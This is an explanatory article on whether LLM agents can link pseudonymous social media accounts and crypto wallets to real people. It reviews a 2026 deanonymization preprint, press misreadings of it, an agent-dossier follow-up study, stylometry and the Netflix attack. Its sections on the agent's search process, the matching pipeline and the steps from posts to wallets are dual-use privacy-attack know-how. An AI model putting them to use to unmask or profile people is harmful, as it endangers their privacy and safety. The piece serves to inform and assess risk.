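# Can AI agents identify crypto wallet owners from social media? The February 2026 preprint and the evidence

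## What the preprint tested and how it became a story about crypto wallets

Deanonymization means linking a pseudonymous account or address to a real person, or to another account of the same person. A pseudonym is a persistent name with no public tie to its user's legal identity. In February 2026, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues released *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review). The preprint showed that AI can link large numbers of pseudonymous accounts on the forums Hacker News and Reddit to their owners or to each other. By the end of the month, some people in the cryptocurrency world were reading the result as a warning that AI could work out who owns a crypto wallet. The researchers had not tried that, and how far their result applies to wallets depends on how wallets work and on what the experiments measured.

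### Why a wallet address is pseudonymous

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that anyone can read, with identical copies kept on many computers. The ledgers of Bitcoin and Ethereum, the best-known blockchains, contain no names. They record a user's funds and transactions under a wallet address, a string of characters that wallet software derives from a secret random number, with no passport or email address required. Whoever holds the secret number can spend the funds. *The Masks We (Think We) Wear* (Wang, Dimova and colleagues, 2026) describes wallets as the main interface through which people manage these addresses, check their balances and use blockchain applications. One wallet can hold many addresses.

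A typical public blockchain is like a bank that publishes every customer's statements with the names blacked out but the account numbers visible. This isn't anonymous, because anyone can use the account number to tell that two payments came from the same customer. The customer is protected only as long as nobody learns whose number it is.

Suppose a designer sends a client an address to pay a $300 bill. The client now knows who owns the address, which the ledger doesn't record. The client can use any of several free websites that display the ledger to look up the address's balance, every earlier payment in or out with its time and amount, and the addresses at the other end. The designer can't undo this, because nobody can delete old entries, and the client can return a year later to read the new ones.

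How much a client learns by linking one address to its owner depends on the owner's habits. Many Ethereum users run most of their activity through one long-lived address, so the client might see nearly all of their history. Bitcoin wallets usually offer a new address for each payment, so the client would see only part of the owner's history unless it could find the other addresses too.

### How researchers score an attack

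The "LLMs" in the preprint's title are large language models, AI systems that read and write text. An AI agent is an LLM that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as web search. For example, it might run a query, read the results and choose what to look up next. An LLM doing a single fixed job, such as summarizing a page it is given, is not acting as an agent.

Researchers use a few terms to evaluate attacks on anonymity, which a small example can illustrate. An attacker has 100 pseudonymous accounts and a list of 1,000 named people. The list includes the owners of only 80 accounts, so the attacker cannot find the other 20 owners there. Posts from one account reveal a city where 40 people on the list live, and a profession that narrows those 40 to five. Those five are the anonymity set, the people who fit everything the attacker knows. A random guess among them would be right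 one time in five, so a careful attacker names nobody, which is called abstention.

Suppose the attacker names someone for 50 of the 100 accounts, abstains on the rest, and gets 45 names right. Precision is the share of guesses that are correct, which here is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Recall is the share of identifiable targets that are correctly identified, which is 45 out of 80, or 56%. Either number means little without the other. An attacker who makes only one guess and gets it right has a precision of 100% but a recall of about 1%. An attacker who never abstains and gets 60 accounts right has a recall of 75% but attributes 40 accounts to the wrong people.

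In their abstract, Lermen and colleagues report "up to 68% recall at 90% precision", against nearly zero recall for the best method without an LLM. If 100 users all have a match in the attacker's list, the attacker would in that best case name 68 correctly and about eight wrongly, and name nobody for the other 24. OECD's *AI Large Language Models Enable Mass Online Deanonymization, Threatening User Privacy* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that misstates the result as "up to 90% accuracy". Most readers would take that to mean that AI unmasks nine users in ten, which is not what Lermen and colleagues found.

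### What the experiments contained

In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, the blog post that accompanied the preprint, Lermen explains that such attacks are awkward to test because nobody can check whether the AI has correctly identified the owner of a truly anonymous account, and researchers do not want to unmask strangers. So for most of the experiments, the group took accounts they already knew belonged to the same person, hid the connection and had the AI look for it.

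One experiment tested whether LLMs could match LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The researchers collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them in their Hacker News biographies. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, then had LLMs pick the right account out of roughly 89,000. Two more experiments used Reddit, where the researchers split each user's comments into two sets. In one, they separated 9,781 users' comments in the largest film community from the same users' comments in five smaller ones. In the other, they separated older comments from newer ones, with a year's gap between them, and asked the LLMs to match 5,000 of the older sets against 10,000 candidates.

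The group also tested an agent with access to the open web. It tried to identify Hacker News users and participants in the Anthropic Interviewer transcripts, a set of anonymized interviews in which scientists talk about their use of AI. According to Lermen, it identified 9 of 125 people from the transcripts.

None of these experiments included a wallet, an address or a transaction, and a larger sample would not have closed that gap. The bulk method takes two collections of text, written by or about people, and looks for pairs that describe the same person. A blockchain address comes with amounts, times and counterparties but hardly any prose, so an LLM would have almost nothing to summarize and compare. An agent with web access is more flexible and could in principle read a ledger as easily as a forum, but the preprint did not test how well it would do so.

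CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out in March 2026 that the people the study identified were not trying hard to keep their personal information off the internet. Lermen and colleagues similarly concede in the preprint that users who link their accounts publicly may reveal more about themselves than users who want to stay hidden, even after the researchers have removed the obvious clues. Wallet owners presumably include both kinds of users, and the careful ones would be harder to identify than the people in the tests.

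### How wallets entered the story

Protos, a crypto news site, published the wallet version of the story on 26 February 2026 under the title *AI agents want to identify your crypto wallet using social media*. It reported that "crypto influencers" were taking the preprint as a terrifying warning. It named one person who had spread the research, Mert Mumtaz, the chief executive of Helius Labs, which builds infrastructure for the Solana blockchain, but it didn't quote him or anyone else. The article is decent evidence that the preprint was circulating in crypto circles, but weak evidence of what people there thought it proved.

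The crypto exchange MEXC republished the piece, price figure included, which put the claim in front of people who trade. It added no evidence.

Outside crypto, people discussed the preprint as a finding about social media accounts. On 2 March, the security specialist Bruce Schneier posted *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (Schneier, 2026), a short note that was almost entirely a quotation from Lermen's blog, and remarked that LLMs turn out to be good at this. Some commenters were more sceptical. One argued that an LLM cannot prove beyond reasonable doubt that two posts have the same author, though its guess might one day persuade a judge to issue a search warrant. Another suspected that little had changed for people who already guard every detail, which would mean the change mainly hurts those who had never seemed worth an investigator's time.

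Daniel Paleka, who co-wrote the preprint, made a similar point to CyberScoop. He said that for anyone whose safety depends on nobody ever spending hours or days identifying them, "this security model is now broken." His claim is about the effort an investigation takes, so it applies to wallet owners only if a patient human investigator could have identified them.

A rumour that AI had broken Bitcoin's cryptography set off a panic on 3 December 2026. Bitcoin's price fell by almost 14% at one point, and the crypto market lost about $200 billion in 24 hours, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), whose title means roughly "AI can already dox everyone". The Chinese technology outlet noted that no public evidence supported the rumour. It then cited a study released two days before the panic as proof that AI can strip away people's privacy without breaking any cryptography.

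*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up study in which an agent compiles a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online. The researchers asked it intrusive questions about the family, relationships and location of consenting volunteers, and it matched professional investigators at one eighteenth of the cost. The abstract mentions home addresses and hidden relatives but not wallets.

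The two December stories describe different dangers, though a nervous owner might confuse them. Someone who broke Bitcoin's cryptography could sign payments as the owner and take the coins. Deanonymizing an address doesn't let an attacker move the coins, but it reveals who owns them, and the attacker could then target that person at home.

### The wallet claim against the paper

Protos told readers that the researchers "didn't focus on crypto wallets specifically", then called the implications for crypto obvious. That wording is too weak, because the preprint tested no wallets. Several other details in the article differed from the preprint, mostly in ways that made the attack look more complete than it is.

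Protos described a four-stage process (extract, search, reason, calibrate) as the work of AI agents. Lermen and colleagues call this pipeline non-agentic. It runs in a fixed order, each LLM gets a prepared text and a narrow job, and no LLM decides where to look next. They tested an agent with web access in a separate experiment, and the figure of less than $4 per attempt, which Protos called the most concerning part, is the cost of running that agent. The article therefore gives the impression of a single system with the pipeline's reach across tens of thousands of accounts and the agent's independence and low cost. The researchers did not build such a system. Their pipeline needs a ready-made list of candidates, and their agent worked on one person at a time.

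The article also says the researchers used "Claude tools", referring to Anthropic's AI. For the pipeline, Lermen and colleagues name Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's GPT. They withhold the agent's configuration, so the preprint doesn't show whether the agent used Claude. The mix-up may come from Anthropic's other ties to the work. Nicholas Carlini, one of the six authors, works at Anthropic and advised on the research, which ETH Zurich directed. The interview transcripts also came from Anthropic. Lermen worked on the project as a fellow of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors.

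The largest pool of candidates in the experiments was the 89,000 Hacker News users, whereas Protos wrote of AI "taking in posts by billions of humans". Lermen and colleagues extended their trend lines to pools of a million and more, but warn readers to allow large margins of error.

Protos made one claim that does not rely on the preprint, that users of two agent products, Claude Cowork and Perplexity Computer, "are already asking AI to connect crypto wallets to activity elsewhere." This is quite likely true, but the article gives no example of such a request and does not say how often the answers are right. That figure would matter most, because an LLM can produce a plausible name for almost anything.

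### Publication status

In March 2026, Tangermann called the paper "yet-to-be-peer-reviewed" in *AI Can Mass-Unmask Pseudonymous Accounts, Research Paper Finds*, as Protos had in February. The paper has since appeared on the 2026 website of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. ICLR's main programme has full peer review, while its workshops review submissions more lightly and often accept work in progress.

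The ICLR entry for *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* isn't labelled as either a main-programme or a workshop paper, but the dates suggest a workshop. ICLR closed submissions to its 2026 main programme in September 2025, and the abstract in the entry reports results on the Anthropic Interviewer transcripts, which Anthropic didn't publish until that December. The abstract also seems to describe a smaller paper than the preprint, since it gives no recall figure and omits the Reddit experiment with the one-year gap.

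A bibliography of computer scientists fits this reading. As of May 2026, its page for *Daniel Paleka* listed the deanonymization paper only as a preprint from February 2026. The page listed an earlier paper of his under the 2025 ICLR proceedings.

Peer review would make little difference to the wallet question, because reviewers could vouch only for the matching of Hacker News and Reddit accounts. The researchers never tried to link accounts to wallets.

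### The three links an attacker needs

An attacker has to make three separate connections to link someone's posts to everything they own on a blockchain, and each can fail for different reasons.

The attacker must connect the account to a person. Lermen and colleagues measured this step, and it is the one where LLMs have clearly changed what is possible. Many people discuss crypto under their own names, so an attacker can skip this step for them.

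The attacker must also connect the posts to a wallet address. Some people reveal the link by posting an address themselves, for instance to collect donations. Otherwise the attacker needs what researchers call an off-chain cue, which is information outside the blockchain, such as a post about a trade, that can be matched to blockchain records. If somebody writes that they have just bought a certain token for two ether (the currency of Ethereum), every address that bought that token for about that amount that day is a candidate. The anonymity set now consists of addresses instead of people, and it is smaller when the post is more precise and the token is traded less.

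The remaining step is to connect that wallet to the owner's other wallets. Investigators do this by address clustering, which uses transaction patterns to group addresses that probably have the same owner. Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, call it an important technique in blockchain forensics and note that police forces use it widely to trace illicit funds. It does not depend on LLMs, and Protos itself lists half a dozen companies, including Chainalysis and Elliptic, that have traced crypto commercially for years. Wallet software may also help link addresses. Wang and colleagues found that it sends signals to websites and blockchain infrastructure that may undermine users' typical assumption that their addresses are independent of one another.

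An attacker need not make these connections in that order. A thief might start with an address that holds a large balance, search for a post that matches one of its trades, and then work out who wrote it, while a tax inspector or a former spouse would start with the name. In both cases, the social media account has to reveal both who its owner is and what that owner did on the blockchain. The preprint's method may easily identify someone who reviews horror films on Reddit and never mentions money there, but the attacker would still have no address to look up.

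## How an AI agent finds the person behind an account

An investigator unmasks an account by building a profile of the user from their posts and then looking for a real person who fits it. Earlier research had shown that LLMs could do the profiling, for instance by working out a user's location, job or income from forum comments, but finding the person still took a lot of human work. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* describes an experiment in which an AI agent did that search as well. An attacker targeting one account would probably work much like this agent, so the experiment is a better guide to that threat than the bulk matching of thousands of accounts.

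### From posts to a name

An LLM first reads the user's posts and writes a profile of the user's background, career and interests. The profile includes both what the user stated, such as a former employer, and what the LLM inferred, such as a rough age. The agent then takes the profile as its search request and works from it rather than from the original posts.

Suppose the description is of a software engineer who studied physics, works on medical imaging near Leeds and sings in a choir. The agent might search for medical imaging firms in the area, read their staff pages and find three engineers with physics degrees. It could then look up all three and find one in a choir's concert programme. Each detail is harmless alone, and a patient human could do the same search, but Lermen and colleagues estimate that their agent does in minutes what could take a human investigator hours.

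The agent also has to decide whether its best candidate is good enough, and it can abstain when the evidence is too weak. In an example based on an interview with a scientist, the agent checks the candidate against every claim it extracted from the transcript before it gives a name. The researchers altered the details of the example to protect the scientist.

### What the researchers took out of the profiles

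Most of the test accounts belonged to people who had revealed their identity somewhere on the site. An agent could have identified many of them by following a link, so the researchers first had an LLM remove from the profiles any detail that would lead straight to the account's owner in a web search. A real attacker would not need this step, since a pseudonymous user has already left such details out.

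Lermen and colleagues give these and other examples. GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and LaTeX is a program for typesetting documents.

| Kind of detail | Example | What a search for it finds | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media handle | u/spez | Steve Huffman | Remove |
| GitHub handle | torvalds | Linus Torvalds | Remove |
| GitHub project | flask | Armin Ronacher | Remove |
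| Project the user founded | A named programming community | The founder | Replace with "founded a programming community" |
| Colleague | Yann LeCun | Meta | Keep |
| Local business | Cafe Carpe Diem | The city | Keep |
| Institution | UCLA | Too many people | Keep |
| Demographics | Male, 40s | Too many people | Keep |
| Interests and tools | Plays chess, uses LaTeX | Too many people | Keep |

The remaining details can reveal a lot when combined, even though each is weak alone. In a classic demonstration, Latanya Sweeney found that zip code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population.

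Keeping colleagues' names is perhaps the most debatable choice. A search for Yann LeCun, a well-known AI researcher, finds LeCun and not the person who mentioned him, but the people who have worked with him are a fairly small group. Many pseudonymous users do name colleagues. Someone trying hard to stay hidden presumably wouldn't, so keeping the names probably made the test easier than many real cases.

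### How many people the agent identified

Lermen and colleagues ran the agent on four groups of people, with very different results:

| Group | Attempts | Right | Wrong | No name given | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 52% | 72% |
| Career posters on Reddit | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 25% | 90% |
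| Scientists in interview transcripts | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 27% | 82% |

As in the bulk test, the Hacker News users had all linked to LinkedIn in their biographies. The preprint's counts for them add up to 337, one short of the total. The academics posted in Reddit's academic communities under usernames that contained their real names. The career posters had shared their LinkedIn pages in a community for software engineers to get feedback on their résumés. The researchers checked the Reddit users' identities by hand and dropped the ambiguous cases.

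The scientists are the most realistic group, because they were the only people in the experiment whose identities the researchers didn't know in advance. Lermen and colleagues selected the 33 of Anthropic's 125 transcripts in which the scientist talked about past research. Anthropic had already redacted parts of them, and the researchers didn't edit them further. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers compared each transcript with the academic profile of the person named. Two transcripts contradicted the profile. The researchers counted the other nine identifications as correct, but nobody has confirmed them, so the 82% precision is less certain than the figures for the other groups.

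In *Agentic LLMs as powerful deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li had already identified six of 24 scientists from the same set of transcripts. Lermen and colleagues say their agent found 50% more matches, which is true of the raw count, but they also tried more transcripts. Their success rate was 27%, only slightly higher than Li's 25%.

The Reddit groups are too small to give precise rates. For Hacker News, the researchers report a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 93% for the agent's precision. For the career posters, nine of the ten names the agent gave were right, and a similar calculation gives a range of about 60% to 98%. The 90% precision in that group isn't good evidence that the agent is as reliable on vague profiles as on detailed ones. The experiment also produced only one combination of precision and recall for each group, so it doesn't show how many people the agent would still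 find if an attacker accepted at most one wrong name in a hundred.

### Why it found some groups more easily

The difference in recall between the Hacker News users and the career posters is too large to be chance, though the difference between the Hacker News users and the academics might be. Lermen and colleagues think the career posters were harder to identify because their posts were less distinctive. Once the direct identifiers were removed, what remained from many of them was general discussion of software engineering, with no employer, project or qualification to set them apart. For example, thousands of people could have written a comment about whether to take a lower salary for remote work.

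People who advertise their LinkedIn profile on Hacker News are probably there partly as professionals, and they may well talk about what they have built and where. Academics also reveal a lot, because the edited profiles kept their institutions and research interests, and universities publish lists of who works on what. The agent was less precise with academics, possibly because members of a research group share an institution and a subject, so it could easily settle on the wrong colleague. This is a guess based on only five wrong answers.

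The agent relied heavily on published work to identify the scientists. Li had shown that an agent could match the projects people described in the interviews to their papers. This works only when someone describes a project in enough detail and has published it under their own name. The 92 scientists the researchers left out had said less about past research, so the agent would probably have done worse on them. The nine scientists it identified are 7% of all 125.

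The agent gave no name for 22 scientists, in some cases because it abstained and in others because it refused. A refusal results from an AI company's safeguards and is little evidence that the scientist was hard to find, so an agent that never refused might have named more of them.

The agent also needs a web page that connects the clues to a name. Without one, even a very unusual job described on a forum won't lead it to a person. The Hacker News users and the career posters all had LinkedIn profiles, which make that connection easy to find. An older result on court cases is consistent with this. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, in *Anonymity at risk?* (2024), found that LLMs could often identify people from Wikipedia text but struggled with anonymized court rulings, where most people don't have a Wikipedia page.

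A crypto trader who posts only about prices would look much like a career poster to the agent. A trader who mentions a start-up, a conference talk and a home city would look more like the Hacker News users, even without giving a name.

### What an attempt costs

Each profile cost $1 to $4 to process, and Lermen and colleagues spent less than $2,000 on all four tests. An attacker also pays for failed attempts, so the cost per correct name depends on recall. That cost was roughly $1.50 to $6 for the Hacker News users and $4 to $16 for the career posters.

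Either way, an attacker could investigate a thousand accounts for a few thousand dollars, without knowing beforehand whether any of the owners were worth targeting. That might be a reasonable gamble for a thief looking for people with large crypto holdings, though the thief would still have to connect the names to wallets.

### Dossiers on people who gave their names

Some attackers already know a person's name and want to learn everything else about them. Paleka and colleagues studied this problem in their December 2026 follow-up, *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, and asked volunteers to judge the dossiers that the agent had written about them. Volunteers, unlike the owner of an unknown account, can check whether the answers are correct.

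According to 爱范儿, the agent used commercial data lookup services as well as the open web. It guessed large numbers of subdomains (the part of a web address before a site's main name) to find pages that searches had missed. It also inferred people's time zones from Git commits, the time-stamped records programmers create when they save changes to their code. A time zone is a weak clue to someone's identity, but it can rule out people in most of the world.

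爱范儿 reported that the agent investigated about 140 people, all of whom had consented. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Eighty-nine volunteers read their dossier in full and rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Four in five found something in it that shocked them, and 27% thought it could seriously harm them or someone close to them.

The agent found some things that nobody had published. It worked out that one volunteer had had an affair from the overlapping dates of two relationships. It found the home address of another, who was certain that it appeared nowhere online. A third volunteer's dossier described a father who had gone missing years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends didn't know.

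The agent also uncovered an anonymous social media account that a volunteer had used for a long time, which is the finding closest to the wallet question. So an agent can sometimes start from a known person and find their anonymous account, as a former spouse or a tax inspector would. 爱范儿 doesn't give a success rate for this, and it may have been rare. Paleka and colleagues say in their abstract that the agent only "occasionally" recovers affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses.

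Neither the abstract nor 爱范儿's account includes a finding about crypto holdings. This is weak evidence that such holdings are hard to find, because the researchers asked the agent about family, relationships and location, not money, so it may not have looked for them.

### The comparison with professional investigators

The volunteers' ratings can't show whether the agent is better than a person, so Paleka and colleagues also compared it with professional investigators. According to 爱范儿, three experienced private investigators and the agent looked into seven volunteers and answered 88 questions fixed in advance. The investigators could use their usual professional tools, and AI if they wanted.

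After about four hours, the professional investigators had answered 55% of the questions correctly on average, at a cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, which is the eighteenfold saving the paper reports. When it continued, it reached 78% for an average of $70, about a quarter of what the investigators cost.

Seven people is a very small sample, and the test favoured the agent because it allowed only online work, while a private investigator can also knock on doors and phone neighbours. But these people were trained and had paid tools, so they are a tougher comparison than the jealous acquaintance or small-time criminal who might use such an agent.

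Paleka and colleagues also asked the volunteers how long a human would need to produce a dossier like theirs, and the median estimate was 30 hours. 爱范儿 calculated that this would cost about $2,200 at the investigators' rates, compared with $100 for the agent. The 30-hour figure rests on guesses by people who mostly don't investigate others for a living, so this comparison isn't a second measurement of the saving.

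### Errors in the dossiers

According to 爱范儿, 97% of the volunteers found at least one error in their dossiers. In one case, the agent found a Facebook account that a family had set up for its cat and listed the cat as the volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, an accusation the volunteer said could end someone's career. The volunteers judged that 13% of the false statements they assessed could do serious harm.

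This is compatible with the high accuracy rating because a 12,800-word dossier makes many claims. If it made 200 claims and each had a 98% chance of being right, about 98% of dossiers would still contain an error. Readers who find many correct details will also tend to believe the wrong ones.

A long dossier can be useful despite a few mistakes, but an attacker trying to identify a wallet's owner needs one particular claim to be right. The 8.2 rating is little help in judging that claim. The mistake about the cat better illustrates how such a claim could be wrong, since the agent found a real account with a real connection to the family but misunderstood the connection.

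One volunteer tried to mislead the agent. According to 爱范儿, the volunteer thanked an imaginary girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed the birth year and home town on social media, and shifted the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. The agent noted in the dossier that its subject seemed to be engaged in light, deliberate obfuscation. Only the imaginary girlfriend had any effect, which was to make the agent use 5% more of its budget on checking. This was a single trial with fairly mild lies, so a more determined effort might work better.

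### Recognition by writing style

Both agents relied on what people had written about themselves, but writing style can also help identify people. Researchers in stylometry, the study of writing style, compare features such as sentence structure and the frequency of function words like "of" and "but", which writers use without much thought whatever the topic. The agent in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* had little chance to use these features because it worked from a summary of facts about the user, which might include where they live but not how they use semicolons.

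In 2026, journalists gave Anthropic's Claude unpublished text and asked it to name the author. Claude couldn't have remembered the passages or found them online, so a correct answer had to come from something in the writing itself. That could have been the style, but a columnist's draft usually also contains the columnist's favourite subjects and opinions, and an informed human reader might make the same guess from those. Stylometry researchers try to control for similarity of topic, which is hard to do with a journalist's own drafts.

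Journalists are also about the easiest authors for an LLM to recognize. LLMs are trained on enormous amounts of web text, where a prolific writer may have hundreds of articles under their own name. Most people have published very little under their real names, and an LLM can't connect a person's prose to their name unless its training data included the two together. If someone posts only under a pseudonym, an LLM might at most recognize the pseudonym.

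A test on well-known writers also can't reveal one of the most likely mistakes, which is naming a famous writer when the real author is obscure. If an unknown blogger writes rather like a famous columnist, an LLM that has read thousands of the columnist's sentences and none of the blogger's might confidently name the columnist. This error couldn't appear in the journalists' trials because the journalists were the right answers. To measure how well the method works, researchers would need to include obscure authors and count how often the LLM names somebody famous instead.

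Researchers have tested stylometry systematically, but on a narrower task. In the PAN series, a long-running set of shared evaluations, software decides whether two texts have the same author. Lermen and colleagues note that these tests include around 100 authors. An attacker on a large forum faces many more. If a method wrongly declared a match for just 1% of pairs, comparing one account with 10,000 others would produce about 100 false matches.

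Writing style could be more useful at the end of a search than at the start. An agent that has narrowed the field to three engineers could compare the account's posts with each engineer's published writing, and a clear resemblance to one might identify the account's owner. Lermen and colleagues suggest that future research combine the two kinds of evidence. Comparing style would work best on people who write at length under both their own name and a pseudonym. A wallet owner who posts only token names and one-line jokes offers much less to compare.

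## How accounts are matched in bulk

Lermen and colleagues' pipeline handles thousands of accounts at once, whereas an agent that investigates people one at a time would take a long time to get through a whole forum. The pipeline compares each target with a fixed list of candidates, first using a method that needs little compute, and then uses an LLM only where that method has found a resemblance. The basic idea comes from a 2008 attack on film ratings, which Lermen and colleagues also adapted as the "classical" baseline for their own method.

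### The Netflix attack

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, announced a $1 million prize for improving its film recommendations. It published 100 million ratings for contestants to use, from about 480,000 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers. It removed their names and left only the films, ratings and dates. Netflix told customers that even if they knew all their own ratings, they probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data.

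In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed that an attacker who knows a few films somebody has watched, with rough ratings and dates, can find that person's complete record. The attacker might learn these details from a chat at the office. The match is possible because each subscriber has rated only a tiny part of the catalogue, and hardly any two have rated a similar selection.

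The attack scores every record, adding points for each known film it contains and more points if the rating and date are close. Each film is weighted by 1/log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated it, so rarely rated films count for more.

The attacker then has to decide whether the top-scoring record is a good enough match. Narayanan and Shmatikov subtracted the second-highest score from the highest, divided the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores, and declared no match if the result was below 1.5. Without such a threshold, the attack would produce many false matches, because seven out of eight customers weren't in the published data and their top-scoring record would always belong to somebody else.

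Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the eight were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings, with dates accurate to within three days, were enough for 68% of the records (a figure unrelated to the 68% in the preprint's abstract). For the other 32%, two ratings narrowed the search to the equivalent of about eight equally likely records.

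Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the attack on a few dozen real users of IMDb, a public film site. For two of them, one Netflix record matched far better than any other, by 28 and 15 standard deviations. Nobody confirmed the matches, and the sample was too small to show how many people were at risk. One of the two records pointed to its owner's political and religious views, which his public ratings had not revealed.

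### The same method on forum profiles

A program can't compare forum posts as directly as film ratings. For the LinkedIn experiment, Lermen and colleagues therefore reduced each person to a checklist of 332 attributes, covering programming languages, cities, companies, schools, job roles and seniority. They took these directly from the LinkedIn profiles but needed an LLM to find them in the Hacker News posts, so even their "non-LLM" method relied partly on an LLM.

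They then scored each pair of profiles by weighted Jaccard similarity:

$$S(P,Q)=\frac{\sum_{i\in P\cap Q} w_i}{\sum_{i\in P\cup Q} w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\log(1+c_i)}$$

Here P and Q are the two people's sets of attributes, and c_i is the number of users who have attribute i. The numerator adds up the weights of the attributes both people have, and the denominator adds up the weights of the attributes either person has. The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no attributes.

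Suppose a LinkedIn profile has three attributes, and two Hacker News accounts each have some of those attributes and no others. The weights below use base-10 logarithms, but any base gives the same scores.

| Attribute | Users who have it | Weight | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows Python | 9,999 | 0.25 | Yes | No |
| Lives in Leeds | 99 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Worked at a small imaging firm | 9 | 1 | No | Yes |
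| Score | | | 0.75 / 1.75 = 0.43 | 1 / 1.75 = 0.57 |

Account B scores higher because its one matching attribute is rare, while A's two are more common. But if B's posts revealed two more attributes of weight 0.5 that the LinkedIn profile lacks, the denominator would grow to 2.75 and B's score would fall to 0.36, below A's. This is a weakness because people share different things on LinkedIn and on a forum. A checklist of 332 attributes can also include few small firms, which are among the best clues.

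The method did very badly, as the results below show, but other methods that predate LLMs had some success. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tried to match anonymous writing to as many as 100,000 candidate authors by style alone, a technique called stylometry. Their algorithm identified 10% of the authors at a precision of over 80%, according to *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), a post about the research. The task was different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But the "near 0%" in Lermen and colleagues' abstract is for the best non-LLM method they tried, and they didn't try stylometry.

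The Netflix attack also works much better on the kind of data it was designed for. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared it with AI agents on Netflix's own ratings. Ko and colleagues drew pools of 1,000 subscribers and gave an agent a few noisy ratings from one subscriber in the pool. The agent could write and run code but not search the web. With eight films, an agent running GPT-5 found the right record 99% of the time, and the 2008 method did about as well. With two films, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and the older method 56%, or 60% when Ko and colleagues let it tolerate date errors as large as the ones they had introduced. Claude 4.5 succeeded 53% of the time with two films, and its results varied a lot between samples.

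On structured data, a good statistical method performs nearly as well as an LLM unless there is very little evidence. A blockchain ledger is also structured data, so LLMs' large advantage on forum posts may shrink when an attacker analyzes transactions.

### Extracting a profile

In the pipeline's first step, an LLM turns everything a user has posted, which can be hundreds of comments, into a short profile. The profile was a biography for Hacker News users and, in the Reddit film experiment, a list of films, each with a rating and a date. Reddit users rarely give marks out of ten, so the LLM estimated the ratings from the tone of the comments.

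In the experiment with older and newer Reddit comments, the researchers first filtered the long comment histories. A cheaper LLM discarded comments that revealed nothing new about their author. A stronger one then condensed the rest into a list of tags, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby, favouring traits likely to last for years.

This step lets the attacker work with ordinary prose from almost any site. For example, someone who complains about the trams in Melbourne and about night shifts on a children's ward has revealed a city and a job. But the LLM can mistake a joke for a fact or leave out the one detail that would have settled the match. In the experiment with older and newer comments, it also declined to summarize 83 users because of inappropriate content, and the researchers dropped them.

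### Searching for a shortlist

The next step narrows the whole pool to a shortlist, because 987 LinkedIn profiles and 89,000 Hacker News accounts make about 88 million possible pairs, and reading them all would take far too much computation. The pipeline converts each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together. A nearest-neighbour search then uses simple arithmetic to find the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target's.

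Embeddings improve on a checklist because they capture meaning. The phrases "paediatric nurse in Melbourne" and "works on a children's ward in Victoria" share almost no words, but their embeddings should be close. The shortlist contained 100 candidates in the LinkedIn and film experiments and 15 in the experiment with older and newer comments.

The closest candidate is often the wrong one. In the experiment with older and newer comments, the right account came first for around 60% of users and was among the top 15 for about 80%. The pipeline could never identify the remaining fifth, because its later steps use only those 15 candidates. A likely reason for the ranking errors is that an embedding reduces a whole profile to a single point, so several vague similarities can outweigh one telling detail.

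Similarity also poorly predicts whether a match is correct. Lermen and colleagues mixed users who had a match in the candidate pool with users who had none, then ranked them all by how similar their best candidate was. The ranking separated the two groups barely better than chance.

### Choosing from the shortlist

An LLM then compares the target's profile with those on the shortlist and picks the best match. Lermen and colleagues illustrate this with invented film reviews. The target loved an actor in a rooftop fight. One candidate liked the same film for its visuals, another thought the actor was miscast, and a third praised him and called the rooftop scene insane. An embedding might place all three close to the target because they reviewed the same film, but the LLM can identify the third as the only one who shares the target's specific opinion.

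In the LinkedIn and film experiments, a second LLM then checked the chosen pair. For each LinkedIn target, the cheap Grok 4.1 Fast picked one account out of 100 or abstained. GPT-5.2, which is more capable but more expensive, then checked only the chosen account instead of all 100.

This step can fail when two people are very similar. Two backend engineers who attended the same university and moved to the same city may look like one person, and if the true match is no longer on the shortlist, the LLM may accept the wrong person. More reasoning helps somewhat. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to high increased recall at 90% precision from 5.2% to 8.5% in the film experiment.

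### Deciding which guesses to trust

The pipeline now has proposed matches for many of the targets, some of them wrong. In the LinkedIn and film experiments, the checking LLM gave each match a confidence score, so the attacker could discard matches below a cut-off. To find recall at 90% precision, the researchers in effect worked down the list from the most confident match to the last point where nine in ten were right, and counted the correct matches up to there.

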